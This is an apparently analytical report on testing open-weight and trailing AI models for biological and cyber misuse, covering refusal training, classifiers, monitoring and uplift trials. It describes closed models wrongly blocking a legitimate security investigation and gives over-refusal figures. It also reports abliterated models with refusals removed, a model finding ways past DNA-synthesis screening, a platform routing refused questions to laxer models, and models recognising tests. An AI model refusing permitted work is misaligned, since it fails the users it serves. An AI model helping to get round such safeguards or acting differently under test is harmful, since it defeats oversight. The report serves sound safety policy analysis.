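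The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. But a professional team can publish an altered version that others run on rented computers. Such republishing is common. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", which describes models altered to remove their refusals, though this count doesn't measure how capable they are.

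The part of the proposal about society's resilience is the least practical. Tse and colleagues say that a society with better defences can safely accept a more capable model. But a model with published weights is available in every country, including those with weak outbreak surveillance or no screening of DNA orders. The developer would have to judge the resilience of the least prepared place where serious harm could start, which it is poorly equipped to do.

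The proposal gives no figure for how much lower the threshold should be and relies on an overall judgement. Under the proposal, the developer can publish the weights if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, should use a staged or restricted release if the risk is in the middle range, and should suspend the release if the risk is above a red line. The GLM-5.3 release described earlier took the middle option.

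The proposal moves in the right direction, because most thresholds call for safeguards that an open-weight developer cannot provide. If a hosted model crosses a threshold, its developer may have to add classifiers and monitor users more closely, whereas an open-weight developer would usually have to withhold the weights, at least for a while. An accurate test therefore matters more for a developer considering publication, even if its model is months behind the frontier.

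### What open release offers in return

Publishing weights has benefits, some of which improve safety. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, look for hidden flaws and study the model's internal workings, which is often impossible through a chat window. They can also attack the model with the same tools criminals would use. Hospitals, companies and governments can run a model on their own premises without sending sensitive data to anyone else, and communities can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect.

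Changing a model can also remove restrictions that should never have been there. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model whose output claimed that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs in China. The output of a model derived from it stated that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such facilities. A developer that publishes the weights cannot allow changes like this without also letting users remove refusals about weapons.

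A weaker model that will do a job can be more useful than a stronger one that refuses, for both attackers and defenders. The strongest recent example comes from cyber defence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, including Claude Opus and Claude Fable, the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attempted attack and blocked it. The company used open-weight models to help instead.

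In a letter of 27 July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible and help people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need models as capable as those their attackers use. The companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that a ban was the wrong response. Just Security (2026) noted that the letter did not mention China, although Chinese models had prompted much of the debate in Washington.

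Anthropic did not sign. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and said the opposite seemed at least as likely. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips used to run open ones. Neither position settles how much an open-weight model helps defenders compared with attackers, which can differ between fields and models.

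The Hugging Face case supports the companies' point about cyber defence, but a better model may help defenders less in biology. A developer could therefore have good reason to publish a model with strong cyber skills and withhold one with equally dangerous biological skills.

Closed models could also serve defenders better if companies gave trusted investigators access with fewer restrictions. RAND recommends managed access of this kind for sensitive systems. The company would still decide who counts as a legitimate user and how quickly to approve them, which is a serious drawback for someone responding to an attack already under way.

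Testing a model before release preserves all of these benefits. The companies' letter opposed a ban, and a developer can test its model thoroughly and still publish it, as OpenAI did. Independent scrutiny after release is useful, but it comes too late to replace testing beforehand. If outside researchers find a dangerous capability the day after publication, the developer can warn people and withdraw the official download, but copies already made will remain in use.

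## What refusal training does and does not prevent

A follower that wants to skip capability tests might argue that what its model knows hardly matters if the model declines every request for help with a weapon. Refusal training is a routine part of building a chatbot, and a developer can do it without first finding out how dangerous the model's knowledge is. Whether refusals can replace tests depends on what the training changes in the model and how well it holds up against someone who keeps trying.

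### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large collection of documents. This gives it broad abilities but no tendency to refuse dangerous requests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers then shape the model's behaviour through further training, usually combining methods.

The simplest method of refusal training is imitation. Developers collect examples that pair dangerous requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, with refusals, and pair harmless requests with useful answers. Training adjusts the model's weights to make responses like these more likely.

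Developers also train models with rewards. People compare several of the model's answers to a question and pick the better ones, and developers turn those choices into a score. The model then produces new answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some developers do this on a larger scale by having another AI system grade the answers according to written principles. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional AI, and OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment.

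All of these methods change how often a model gives a certain kind of response. Suppose a model answers a question about growing a dangerous virus 95 times out of 100 before the training and 5 times afterwards. Those 5 answers may be as accurate as the earlier 95, because the training rewarded the model for declining and did not erase the information. The Forum says current methods "modify surface-level behaviors without altering underlying model capabilities", and that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo them.

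SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows how much dangerous capability refusal training can leave in place. SecureBio asked the model to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening software used by DNA suppliers. The version meant for release refused outright. A version without trained refusals achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded on this task. It reliably found a known way to evade one commercial screening program, although SecureBio thought a criminal would find the method inconvenient in practice.

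Models with similar knowledge can also differ in how often they refuse. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) tested four models on chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger safety filters, then on the same questions rewritten as requests an attacker might make. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the mild questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The models are old, and the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so the mild questions were only a stand-in for a full capability test. Even so, the two models' chemistry knowledge alone would not have been enough to predict which one would refuse more often.

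### Safeguards that work in other ways

Developers often use the word "safeguards" for several measures that fail in different circumstances. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) lists training the model to handle dual-use requests alongside monitoring, enforcement, expert red-teaming and security. A developer behind the frontier that claims to have safeguards may have only the training.

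Classifiers work separately from the model's trained refusals, so they can still block an answer if someone gets past those refusals. Some simple classifiers examine the model's intermediate calculations instead of its words and may detect a problem in a conversation that looks harmless.

Monitoring many conversations over time can reveal a pattern that no single request would show. Vetted access, which companies usually call trusted access, depends on who is asking. For example, a developer might check a vaccine researcher's identity and purpose, then provide a less restricted version of the model. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's plan to offer reduced cyber refusals at launch only to a small group it had approved separately.

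Refusal training and user monitoring can reinforce each other. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more kinds of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This only works if the company can see who is using the model, which it can't do if people run the weights themselves.

Unlike refusal training, removing hazardous material from the training data aims to prevent the model from learning the information.

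### What refusals achieve

Refusals stop many people who ask directly for something dangerous and give up when the model declines. This matters because most developers' biological threat scenarios involve novices, some of whom may also be impatient.

Refusals also add effort and delay. Suppose a model answers one dangerous request in 20, and someone needs answers to ten different questions. On average, that person needs 200 attempts instead of 10. If the model answers one request in 100, the average rises to 1,000. Each attempt takes time and gives the person another chance to lose interest or make a mistake.

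A refusal on a developer's own servers also leaves a record. One refused question about a pathogen may come from a curious student, but 100 from the same account in a week would give a monitoring team good reason to investigate.

Refusal training does not reduce what the model is capable of. The UK's AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, without the public version's cyber guardrails, on a simulated company network that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to break into. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the model broke in on all 12 attempts, and the median run cost $168. Ordinary users should get far less help, but only as long as the guardrails work.

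Trained refusals do not stop anyone who has a model's weights, because the refusals are cheap to remove, as RAND found. Persistent users have also repeatedly got past refusals on hosted models, and the head of a company that tests AI defences told CBS News that this is now common.

### What an answer rate measures

Developers often measure how well refusals work by the share of dangerous questions on a list that the model answers. In its 2025 safety framework, xAI committed to keeping this rate below 1 in 20 "restricted queries" for models with dangerous capabilities. AI Lab Watch pointed out that xAI did not say whether the limit applied only to plain questions or also to questions from people trying to get around the refusals.

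A limit of 1 in 20 is less strict than it sounds because an attacker can ask more than once. If the chance of an answer is p on each attempt, the chance of at least one answer in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 5%, the chance after 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

| Attempts | Answer rate of 5% | Answer rate of 1% | Answer rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
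| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely quite true. A model might always answer 5 of the 100 questions on a list and never answer the other 95. Repeating a question would then make no difference, because the model would either answer it on the first try or never answer it. Asking each question once can't distinguish this model from one that has a 5% chance of answering each question.

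Attackers can also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. In the worst case, someone finds an approach that works on almost every question. AI Lab Watch notes that the model's resistance to other approaches then no longer matters, because the attacker can use the successful one every time. Such a weakness would barely change an average over a fixed list of questions.

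Measured refusal rates also depend on the choice of questions. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered 0% or 1% of harmful queries, even under attack, but the model's rate on a separate test, AgentHarm, was 14%. AI Lab Watch suspected that xAI's own list was unrealistic and perhaps included only questions that openly stated a wish to do harm. Real users seldom state such a wish. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on detecting misuse, told The New York Times that nobody announces a plan to build a biological weapon "in a comic book kind of way".

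Short lists of questions also leave statistical uncertainty. A model that refuses all 100 questions could still answer up to about 3% of similar ones, because a model with that answer rate would refuse all 100 about 5% of the time. According to the table, even a 1% rate gives a patient attacker a good chance of getting an answer.

AI Lab Watch recommends having people attack the model as real users would and planning how to respond quickly when an attack works. Both take ongoing work because safeguards can change within weeks of a release, as Grok 4's did.

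### The missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before its public release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers received several variants of the model with different safeguards. The "railfree" variant had no biological safeguards. Another kept its trained refusals, but OpenAI had switched off the biological classifiers around it. The rest had the full safeguards planned for the product.

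SecureBio again used the task of getting past DNA screening. The new model refused 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them, even without classifiers. In some cases the new model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. That lowers the immediate danger, but a user could apply the same advice to a dangerous sequence.

SecureBio reported its early findings on 30 October, and by 6 November OpenAI had supplied an updated variant.

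| Variant | Trained refusals | Classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree | None | Off | 0% |
| First variant without classifiers | Present but rarely triggered | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated variant without classifiers | Repaired | Off | 100% |
| Three variants with full safeguards | Present | On | 100% |

In the variants with full safeguards, the classifiers blocked every request in the assessment, so ordinary users would probably never have gotten help with this task. But testing only the finished product would have produced a perfect score and missed the fault in the model's trained refusals. SecureBio considers those refusals important because attackers may get past the classifiers and OpenAI may turn the classifiers off for approved users.

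The fault had little to do with capability. Without safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on the screening task and the older GPT-6 Astra scored 72.8%, yet one had refused all of the work and the other almost none. A follower therefore can't assume that its next model will refuse as reliably as its last one, even if the two are equally capable.

SecureBio's summary shows that the repair worked on this task but not whether it works on others, and a developer can fix the behaviour that testers complain about while leaving similar gaps elsewhere. In a passage quoted by thezvi, OpenAI says it adjusted the model's refusal boundaries after noticing that the model had become easier to jailbreak. OpenAI also saw more signs that the model could recognise when it was being tested. If it can, its refusal rate in tests may differ from its rate in ordinary use.

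OpenAI found the problem in time because it had several layers of protection and let outsiders test them one at a time. The variant without classifiers is the closest equivalent to what a developer releases when it publishes its weights. If OpenAI had published the first version's weights, the only remaining protection would have been a 2.1% refusal rate on this task.

### How Anthropic found suspicious biology research

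Monitoring can catch things that refusals miss. The biology section of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the five cases behind the bans mentioned in the previous section, all of which involved scientists. Anthropic believes no private company had previously published evidence of possible biological weapons work on its own platform. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and it does not claim the scientists meant harm.

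The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research on changes to a mosquito-borne virus that affect how easily it spreads and how well it evades the immune system. It suggested that civilians would do the work at a military research institute. The classifier blocked every related exchange. Anthropic then investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer its services.

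Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the networks that had hidden the users' locations, and informed governments and other AI companies. The operator was back within days. The platform's developer then changed it so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models made by other companies. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had presented the job as a remedy for excessive refusals.

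Here, the strongest model's safeguards pushed the most sensitive questions towards models that refused less. This counts against followers' argument for testing less, which assumes that anyone with bad intentions will use the strongest model available.

The second case supports the same conclusion. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are among the company's weakest. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical and much smaller than a stronger model would have given. The models' limited ability kept the danger down, and Anthropic could judge this because it already knew that neither could handle expert-level biology research.

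Anthropic's classifiers did not stop the other three cases. In one, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application about the virus family that includes smallpox. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, so nothing blocked the request. In the other two, researchers worked on toxins that could become either medicines or weapons. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential, and had deliberately chosen not to block research like this.

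Refusal training would work poorly in the same cases, because a model usually has access only to the conversation. Much of Anthropic's concern came from the institutions involved and the efforts to conceal who was asking, which lay outside the individual messages. The company concludes that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

Outsiders can't check this account, and Anthropic can describe only the misuse it detected and sells the kind of hosted, monitored service that the report recommends. But the report includes some unflattering details, such as the operator's quick return, which make it more believable as a record of what bans can and can't do.

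Refusals prevent more misuse when they can lead to bans. Suppose a model answers 5% of dangerous requests, and each refused request has a 20% chance of leading to a ban. On each attempt, the attacker has a 5% chance of getting an answer and a 19% chance of being banned (20% of the remaining 95%). If neither happens, the attacker tries again. The chance of getting an answer before a ban is therefore 5/(5 + 19), or about 21%. Without monitoring and bans, the attacker could keep trying until the model answered.

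If the attacker can open four more accounts after the first ban, the chance of at least one answer rises to about 69%. With an answer rate of 1% instead of 5%, it would be about 22%. Better refusals are therefore worth having, but much of their value depends on the developer's monitoring and its ability to make it hard for banned users to return. This calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent.

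### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Any refusal can fail, because the model still contains the dangerous information. Filtering the training data addresses this weakness by keeping the model from learning that information. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can search for worrying terms or train classifiers to find documents about weapons development and detailed methods of attack, and then remove them before training.

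Filtering the training data should also give longer-lasting protection than refusal training. Someone can undo refusals just by changing the model's behaviour, but to undo filtering they have to find the missing material and teach it to the model. Tse and colleagues cite research on resistance to harmful fine-tuning that supports this. Unlearning, an alternative, is meant to remove specific knowledge from a finished model, but the Forum warns that a little further training may bring it back.

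Filtering training data has worked better in some cases than in others. As described in the previous section, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar model trained without the same filtering. The Forum suggests this may be because a model can combine harmless facts into something dangerous even if no single document in its training data described the result.

Biology is still a better candidate for filtering than cybersecurity. Some of the most dangerous biological knowledge concerns particular pathogens and techniques, and much of it comes from specialised papers that most users will never need. A model can't easily work out the missing results, because discovering them took laboratory work. Removing this material harms some valuable work, including vaccine research, but a chatbot without it could still write letters, explain school biology and fix software.

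Cyber skill is much harder to separate from ordinary usefulness. Repairing a software flaw and exploiting it both require understanding how it works, so a model trained to write and debug software learns much of what both tasks require. It can also practise attacks on a computer and see immediately whether they work, so it may relearn through trial and error what a filter removed. The Forum notes that defenders rely on the same knowledge, so a strict filter would make the model less useful to them too.

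Filtering is also less dependable for followers that train on a stronger model's outputs. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that a model trained this way can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied conversations contain little about either subject. The new model learns general reasoning that carries over to other fields. A follower could remove every document about pathogens from such a dataset and still produce a more dangerous model than it expected.

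Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging this practice, and its summary gives no figures for the gain. But a developer can easily check whether the finding holds for a model it has just trained by running biology and cyber tests on it.

### The cost of refusing legitimate work

Training a model to refuse more requests can make it safer but less useful. If developers respond to each new jailbreak by making a model more cautious, it may start to refuse ordinary medical questions, a problem the Frontier Model Forum calls over-refusal.

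SecureBio's refusal test, BioTIER, measures how often a model answers high-risk questions and how often it refuses safe ones. According to SecureBio, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk questions and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk questions with the help of classifiers.

Because dangerous questions are rare, even a small error rate can make a model refuse far more harmless questions than dangerous ones. Suppose users ask a million biology questions, 100 of them dangerous. A model that refuses 66% of dangerous questions and 1% of harmless ones would refuse 66 dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones, or roughly 150 harmless questions for each dangerous one. The real number of harmless refusals is probably lower, because some of the safe questions in BioTIER are close to risky topics, and everyday questions should be easier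 to recognise as harmless.

Now suppose the developer makes the model stricter, so that it refuses 95 of the dangerous questions and 3% of the harmless ones. It now refuses 29 more dangerous questions and about 20,000 more harmless ones than before. That may be worthwhile if answering one of the 29 could have led to a pandemic, but it would not be if the model was too weak in biology to help anyone cause one.

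Refusals often turn away the people with the most to contribute. Vaccine researchers need to discuss pathogens, and security teams need to analyse attacks, as Hugging Face found when closed models blocked its investigation. Some of these users will move to a model that refuses less. The platform in Anthropic's first case described its customers as sensitive to blocked requests and changed its service to suit them. A follower competing for such users has a commercial reason to refuse less than the leaders.

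Vetted access reduces the burden of refusals on people who can prove who they are and what they need. But the developer has to check identities, monitor users who have fewer restrictions, and decide how much private information to collect. A large company can hire a team for this. A developer behind the frontier with 20 employees would probably have to choose between turning legitimate researchers away and trusting them with very little checking.

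### Whether refusals can replace capability tests

AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) distinguishes two ways to argue that a model is safe. A developer can show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities or that it is safe despite having them. Until mid-2025, the leading companies made the first kind of argument. Then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and began to rely on safeguards.

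A developer behind the frontier that offers its model's refusals in place of misuse tests is arguing that its safeguards are adequate, but with less to support the claim than the leading companies had. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI relied mainly on filters that block harmful outputs and on security to keep the weights from being stolen. Even so, AI Lab Watch thought that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their protections against misuse were robust. It found Google DeepMind's account nearly empty and xAI's claims doubtful.

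Relying on refusals instead of comparing capabilities would not save much money either. The developer would have to red-team the refusals again whenever further training might have changed the model's behaviour, as happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. That testing is more expensive than an automated capability comparison, which takes a few days.

Capability tests also help a developer decide what to refuse. Anthropic gave some of its 2025 models lighter safeguards because tests had shown that they could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It could not rule out such help from its newest models, so it restricted a much wider range of questions on them. A trailing developer that has not tested its model has to guess what to restrict. It may frustrate biologists by refusing questions that its model knows too little to make dangerous, or it may guard biology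 closely and overlook the model's unusual talent for finding software flaws.

Refusals can't replace any part of capability testing for a developer that publishes its model's weights. A developer behind the frontier also can't use refusals to justify less testing if its model refuses as little as GLM-5.2 did in SaferAI's tests.

A developer that hosts its model has more options, but it still needs to run the quick tests in each dangerous field. If the model scores near a threshold, the developer could reasonably assume it is dangerous, skip an expensive human trial, and spend the money on classifiers, monitoring and testers who try to get past them.

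## What a follower's tests can tell anyone

A test is worth paying for if at least one possible result would change what someone does. After a worrying result, a follower could add safeguards, postpone the release or keep the weights private. A government institute might examine the model too, and a firm that fine-tunes the model would know which tests to repeat. Leaders' tests give all of them an early warning, but only a test of the follower's own model can show whether that model has reached the dangerous level.

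### When a test is worth its cost

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 followers each plan to release a hosted model, and 20 of the models exceed a threshold for dangerous biological capability, but nobody knows which. A quick screening test costs $50,000 per model and flags 70% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones.

If the test flags a model, its developer adds safeguards. The safeguards cost $2 million if the model is safe. If the model is dangerous, they have a net benefit of $50 million, which is what society would gain by lowering the chance of a $50 billion catastrophe by 1 in 1,000.

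| | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Screen flags the model | 14 | 98 |
| Screen clears the model | 6 | 882 |

Safeguards on the 14 dangerous models avoid $700 million of harm. Needless safeguards on 98 safe models cost $196 million, and the tests cost $50 million. Screening all 1,000 models therefore produces a net benefit of $454 million, or $454,000 per model.

Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, meaning over the threshold, d the chance that the test flags a dangerous model, and f the chance that it flags a safe one. Let H be the harm avoided by acting on a dangerous model, K the loss from acting on a safe one, and c the cost of the test. Compared with releasing the model untested, testing it is worth pdH − (1 − p)fK − c.

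With these numbers, the screen is worth running only when p is between about 0.7% and 10%. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous falls below that range. When p is above the range, the developer should add safeguards without waiting for a result, because the test misses 3 in 10 dangerous models.

Suppose the developers could also run a full uplift trial for $2 million, close to what the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues cost. Of the 888 models that the screen cleared, 6 are dangerous, so even a perfect trial would avoid only about $340,000 of harm per cleared model. The developers already intend to add safeguards to the 112 flagged models, so a trial could only help them avoid adding unnecessary ones. That would save at most $1.75 million per flagged model, which is still less than the trial costs.

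A trial makes more sense when acting on a false alarm is expensive. If a developer planned to publish its model's weights, withholding a safe model might cost the developer and its users $20 million. A flagged model has a 12.5% chance of being dangerous. Withholding it would avoid an average of $6.25 million of harm at an average cost of $17.5 million, so the developer would publish despite the flag. A trial that caught 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones could change that decision, and would be worth about $1.9 million more than it cost. If the harm were much larger, which is plausible because nobody can recall published weights, withholding the model would be better even without a trial.

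The result depends heavily on H, which nobody knows well. The screen pays for itself only if acting on a dangerous model avoids at least about $18 million of harm, so someone who thinks the danger is ten times smaller than in the example would not run it. The calculation also leaves out sales lost to delay, which could far exceed the $2 million a developer pays for the work if a trial takes more than a year.

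The developer pays for the test and the safeguards, but nearly all of the $50 million benefit goes to people outside the company. A manager who counted only the company's own costs would never run the screen, even when society as a whole would gain.

### Knowing which field a developer is behind in

A follower that wants to skip even the screen has to show that p is very small. Its usual evidence is a general benchmark, but a model can trail overall and still rival the leaders at hacking, as GLM-5.3 did. To rule that out, the developer has to run the tests it wanted to skip, in each dangerous field.

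The general ranking does provide some information. Suppose the leading model is over the biological threshold, and that 5 of 100 models trailing it by six months overall match it in biology. Any particular follower is then unlikely to be dangerous. But p is still at least 5%, well above the level at which the screen is worth running, and the ranking doesn't show which five models match the leader.

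Even tests within one field can show different amounts of improvement. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) compares the new model with Grok 4, released the previous year. Accuracy on a test of reading figures from biology papers rose from 29% to 66%, which xAI attributes to training on images. Accuracy on the virology test went from 55% to 54%. Someone who saw only the virology results might conclude that the new model was no better at biology.

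A follower that claims to be behind also needs a leader's score on the same test. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological tests of eight developers and found that such comparisons were rare outside public question sets. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini was about as capable overall as Claude Opus 4, but it was unclear how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial on bioweapon planning. Followers therefore have to rely mainly on public tests, which are the easiest for developers to prepare for.

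Developers know some things about their models before testing them. A small company knows whether it trained its model on laboratory protocols or collections of software exploits. If it used neither, did not train on a stronger model's outputs, and has a model that struggles with school-level science, p may be below 0.7%. This reasoning works only for models that are weak in absolute terms, so it does not help a follower whose model performs about as well as the leaders' did six months ago.

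### What a score on a question set means

Question sets are the obvious choice for a cheap screening test. According to Ho and Berg, automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations in mid-2025, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

Most of the test sets that researchers had described publicly were already nearing saturation, the point at which models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate them. In early 2023, models scored below expert level on most of the sets. By June 2025, the best models had clearly passed the experts and were approaching perfect scores. The Virology Capabilities Test was the main exception, but two models have since outscored every expert who took it.

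A saturated test can still be useful for a follower, even though it cannot show which of two leading models is better at biology. Ho and Berg consider a low score a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, but they call high scores "highly ambiguous". An old, easy test may therefore be enough for the developers with the best claim to lighter testing, while a developer whose model scores near the top needs a harder one.

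Some sets are also closer to real weapons work than others. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of multiple-choice questions that resemble a textbook quiz, and it was designed partly to help developers remove hazardous knowledge from models. In one part of LAB-Bench, the model has to find errors inserted into published protocols, but an attacker could simply look up the correct version. Ho and Berg think the virology test is much more informative, because it covers practical problems whose solutions are hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on the test's questions in their own specialties.

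Scores also depend on the test setup. xAI has published three virology scores for Grok 4: 60% for the version sold to businesses, 71% for the consumer version and, in the later card, 55%. The first two, from 2025, cover only the questions without images. The later card does not mention that restriction, which may explain part of the difference. All three scores are far above the experts' 22.1%, so each would have given the same reason for caution. The 16-point spread would matter if the danger level were 65%, because only the consumer version's score would exceed it.

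Low scores need more scrutiny, because they are only a lower bound on what the model can do. Ho and Berg point out that developers may have an incentive to test or report too little, since a worrying result brings extra work. They suggest trusting outside testers such as UK AISI and RAND more, though outside tests were less frequent and some of the published results did not name the models. A follower's customers and government can't learn anything about that follower from an anonymous result.

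A more elaborate test can be just as hard to interpret. In its planning trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the threshold for significant added risk at five times the average score of people with only the internet. That average was 25%, which put the threshold at 125%, and Anthropic did not say in the system card whether scores could exceed 100%. Ho and Berg concluded that the existing tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections because the tests could not rule out the danger.

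### What the laboratory trial shows about newer models

The trial by Hong and colleagues was meant to measure the practical laboratory skills that written tests leave out. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) finished its core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), so two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

The researchers had expected many more people to finish. They planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed separately predicted 27% and 12%, so they also greatly underestimated how hard the tasks would be for novices.

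Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

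With this change, the trial in the earlier example, which had a 36% chance of catching a dangerous model and a 5% chance of a false alarm, would no longer be worth running before an open-weight release, because its cost would exceed its value by about $0.6 million. A developer that pays for a trial needs enough participants, or easier intermediate goals, to learn something useful from it.

The intermediate steps were more informative than the final results. The AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier. This suggests that the models helped people get started and make progress, even though few reached the end.

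The models were least helpful with molecular cloning, in which participants had to assemble pieces of DNA. For this task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

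Newer models have improved at some of these things. xAI's models were not in the trial, but Grok 4.20 solved 67% of written cloning problems, up from 45% for Grok 4, and its accuracy on scientific figures more than doubled. People have also become more used to working with AI. The trial therefore can't rule out a larger effect from 2026 models. It can't show that there is one either, because a model that answers written cloning questions well may still be little help to someone with contaminated cells.

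The trial may be more relevant to followers than to today's leaders. Participants did most of their work with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. The developer of a model about as capable overall as GPT-5, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, could reasonably cite the trial as evidence that its model would not suddenly enable novices to build viruses. The developer would first need to check that the model was not unusually strong in biology, since similar overall capability does not rule that out.

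Conditions in the trial were easier in some ways and harder in others than an attacker would face. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or avoid attention, and the models had no safety classifiers. But the participants had only eight weeks and could not ask other people for help. Hong and colleagues advise against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. An attacker with more time, better tools or more practice with AI might get further.

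### Grok 4 and its missing report

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI presented the model as one of the strongest in the world rather than as a follower's model. The company had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments.

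Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless". He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Marks's questions remained unanswered, and outsiders could not use the tests to decide how worried to be.

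The results followed on 20 August, when xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported scores measured without safeguards. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, one version of Grok 4 scored 47% and the other 44%, compared with 38.4% for human experts. Its virology scores were around three times the experts' average. xAI said it had added filters for biological and chemical weapons because of these capabilities.

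These results changed what xAI did, even though they came from simple public tests. But xAI added the filters late. According to AI Lab Watch, Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards when it came out in July. Either the July tests failed to detect its strength in biology, or xAI released the model before acting on the results.

The first version of the card also described tests in which UK AISI found that Grok 4 without safeguards posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert create a chemical or biological weapon, as other leading models did. It was about as capable at hacking as its rivals but less capable than human professionals. xAI removed this passage on 21 or 22 August without announcing the change, and the card still gives 20 August as the date of its last update.

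AI Lab Watch did not know why xAI removed the passage. xAI kept the reassuring conclusion about hacking, which it now attributes to unnamed "third-party testing", but deleted the outside finding about weapons. That finding was more informative than the benchmark scores because it was directly about whether the model could help a non-expert. Anyone who read the card a few days after publication would not have seen it.

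xAI's tests of hacking had a different problem. A draft of its safety framework from February 2025 had included example thresholds, but the final version did not, and Grok 4's results were well above the draft's examples. xAI did not say what score would count as dangerous. Without a threshold or some other rule, a developer can run a test, publish the score and carry on exactly as planned.

By April 2026, xAI was publishing more. The card for Grok 4.20 included a wider range of biology tests, which xAI again ran without safeguards, and xAI reported adding filters in response. Outside testers tried to get past the model's refusals and looked for deceptive behaviour, but the card doesn't mention any outside test of its dangerous capabilities.

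The newer card still has flaws. Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several working together, but xAI reported its dangerous capabilities only for the single-agent version. The card also says the model did worse than humans on cloning problems, but its own results give the model 67% and humans 60%. This mistake makes the model look less capable than it was to anyone who reads the text without checking the numbers.

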